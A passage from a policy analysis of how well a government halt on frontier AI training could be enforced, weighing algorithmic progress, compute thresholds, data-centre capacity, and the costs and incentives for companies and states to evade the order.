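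The gains from better algorithms may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to a few changes that help more in larger runs, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a tiny run but improves it a thousandfold in a very large one. If future advances are like this, a developer confined to a small cluster would gain less than the averages suggest. Researchers would also struggle to tell which new methods work at full scale if testing them at that scale were illegal.

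An order that defines a frontier run by a fixed number of operations also becomes less effective as compute requirements fall. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* indicates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so a ban on training runs larger than GPT-4.5's would have allowed GPT-5.

### Two weeks or two years

The table applies three rates of progress to the example run. It shows how many H100e a run starting some time after the halt begins would need to train an equally capable model in 90 days.

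| Yearly reduction in compute needed | After two weeks | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 312,000 | 108,000 | 36,000 |
| 10-fold | 298,000 | 32,500 | 3,250 |
| 60-fold | 278,000 | 5,400 | 90 |

Algorithmic progress hardly matters in a two-week halt. A developer would also need most of that time to find machines, transfer its files and get the run working again. Even if the compute outside the large clouds were several times larger than estimated here, it would make little difference, provided the order reached every supplier the developer was already using.

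After a year at even the slowest rate, the CoreWeave site at Helios could carry out the run. After two years at that rate, a site only slightly larger than Dalton would be enough. At a tenfold rate, the run would need about 1,300 Blackwell chips, and no inspectorate could watch every room that might hold them. The last figure in the table, 90 H100e, is hard to believe because it assumes that an exceptional rate continues unchanged while frontier training is halted. But enforcement through large sites would become useless before the halt had lasted long enough to test that figure.

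The supply of chips would grow at the same time. If the residual compute kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and requirements fell threefold, the number of halted-frontier runs that fit in it would rise nearly eightfold in the first year. An evader couldn't start a gigawatt-scale data centre after the order and use it within a year, because building one takes about two years, according to Epoch AI, but many are already under construction. If the projections hold, Cedar Rapids, Lake Mariner, Helios, Sines and Stargate UAE could each hold the example run by January 2028, in addition to Colossus 2 and Nusajaya.

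GPT-4 was the most capable model when OpenAI released it in 2023. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs of that size every month. A government that had halted training at GPT-4's level would by then have been trying to stop runs that needed only a small part of one data centre.

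The rules for a long halt would therefore have to tighten over time. Officials would need to lower the size threshold for site registration, probably every few months, and restrict deliveries of new chips for owners who refused inspection. They might also have to limit the smaller experiments that produce better algorithms, which a halt on frontier training would not cover.

### Does a halt have to be airtight?

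Supporters of a halt can reply that it only needs to make evasion so slow and expensive that few would try. For commercial developers this is fairly convincing. A developer that found only 80,000 H100e would need a year for the example run. If the halt lasted less than about nine months, the developer would finish sooner by obeying and then doing the run in three months on its full cluster. The argument weakens as the halt gets longer. In a two-year halt, a developer with more than about 36,000 H100e would finish sooner by evading, before counting any algorithmic progress.

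A large developer could afford to rent or build the cluster for the example run, so cost alone would be a weak deterrent. At the price Google pays SpaceX per chip, renting the 130,000 Blackwell chips would cost about $1.1 billion a month, or $3.3 billion in all. Anthropic spent three times that total on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. Building the cluster would cost about $11 billion, judging by the estimated cost of Dalton. The developer would have much more trouble earning the money back, because it couldn't openly sell a model it had trained illegally. It would also have to hide the run from its lenders and rely on every engineer involved to keep quiet.

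The exception is a developer that wants the model mainly for its own research. Governments would then have to rely mainly on the risk of prosecution to deter it.

A determined state has even less reason to give up. It needs no customers, it can order its engineers to keep quiet, and its own police won't raid the site. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a national project that spends $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of the American economy as the Apollo programme at its peak. Such a project could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in a 100-day run, 120 times as many as the example run. A cluster for the example run would cost less than 5% of one year's budget.

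Few states could get the chips for such a project without American permission. China could, at least on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100e. That site, which runs Huawei's own chips, could complete the example run in a little over nine months, and no order to an American company would stop it.
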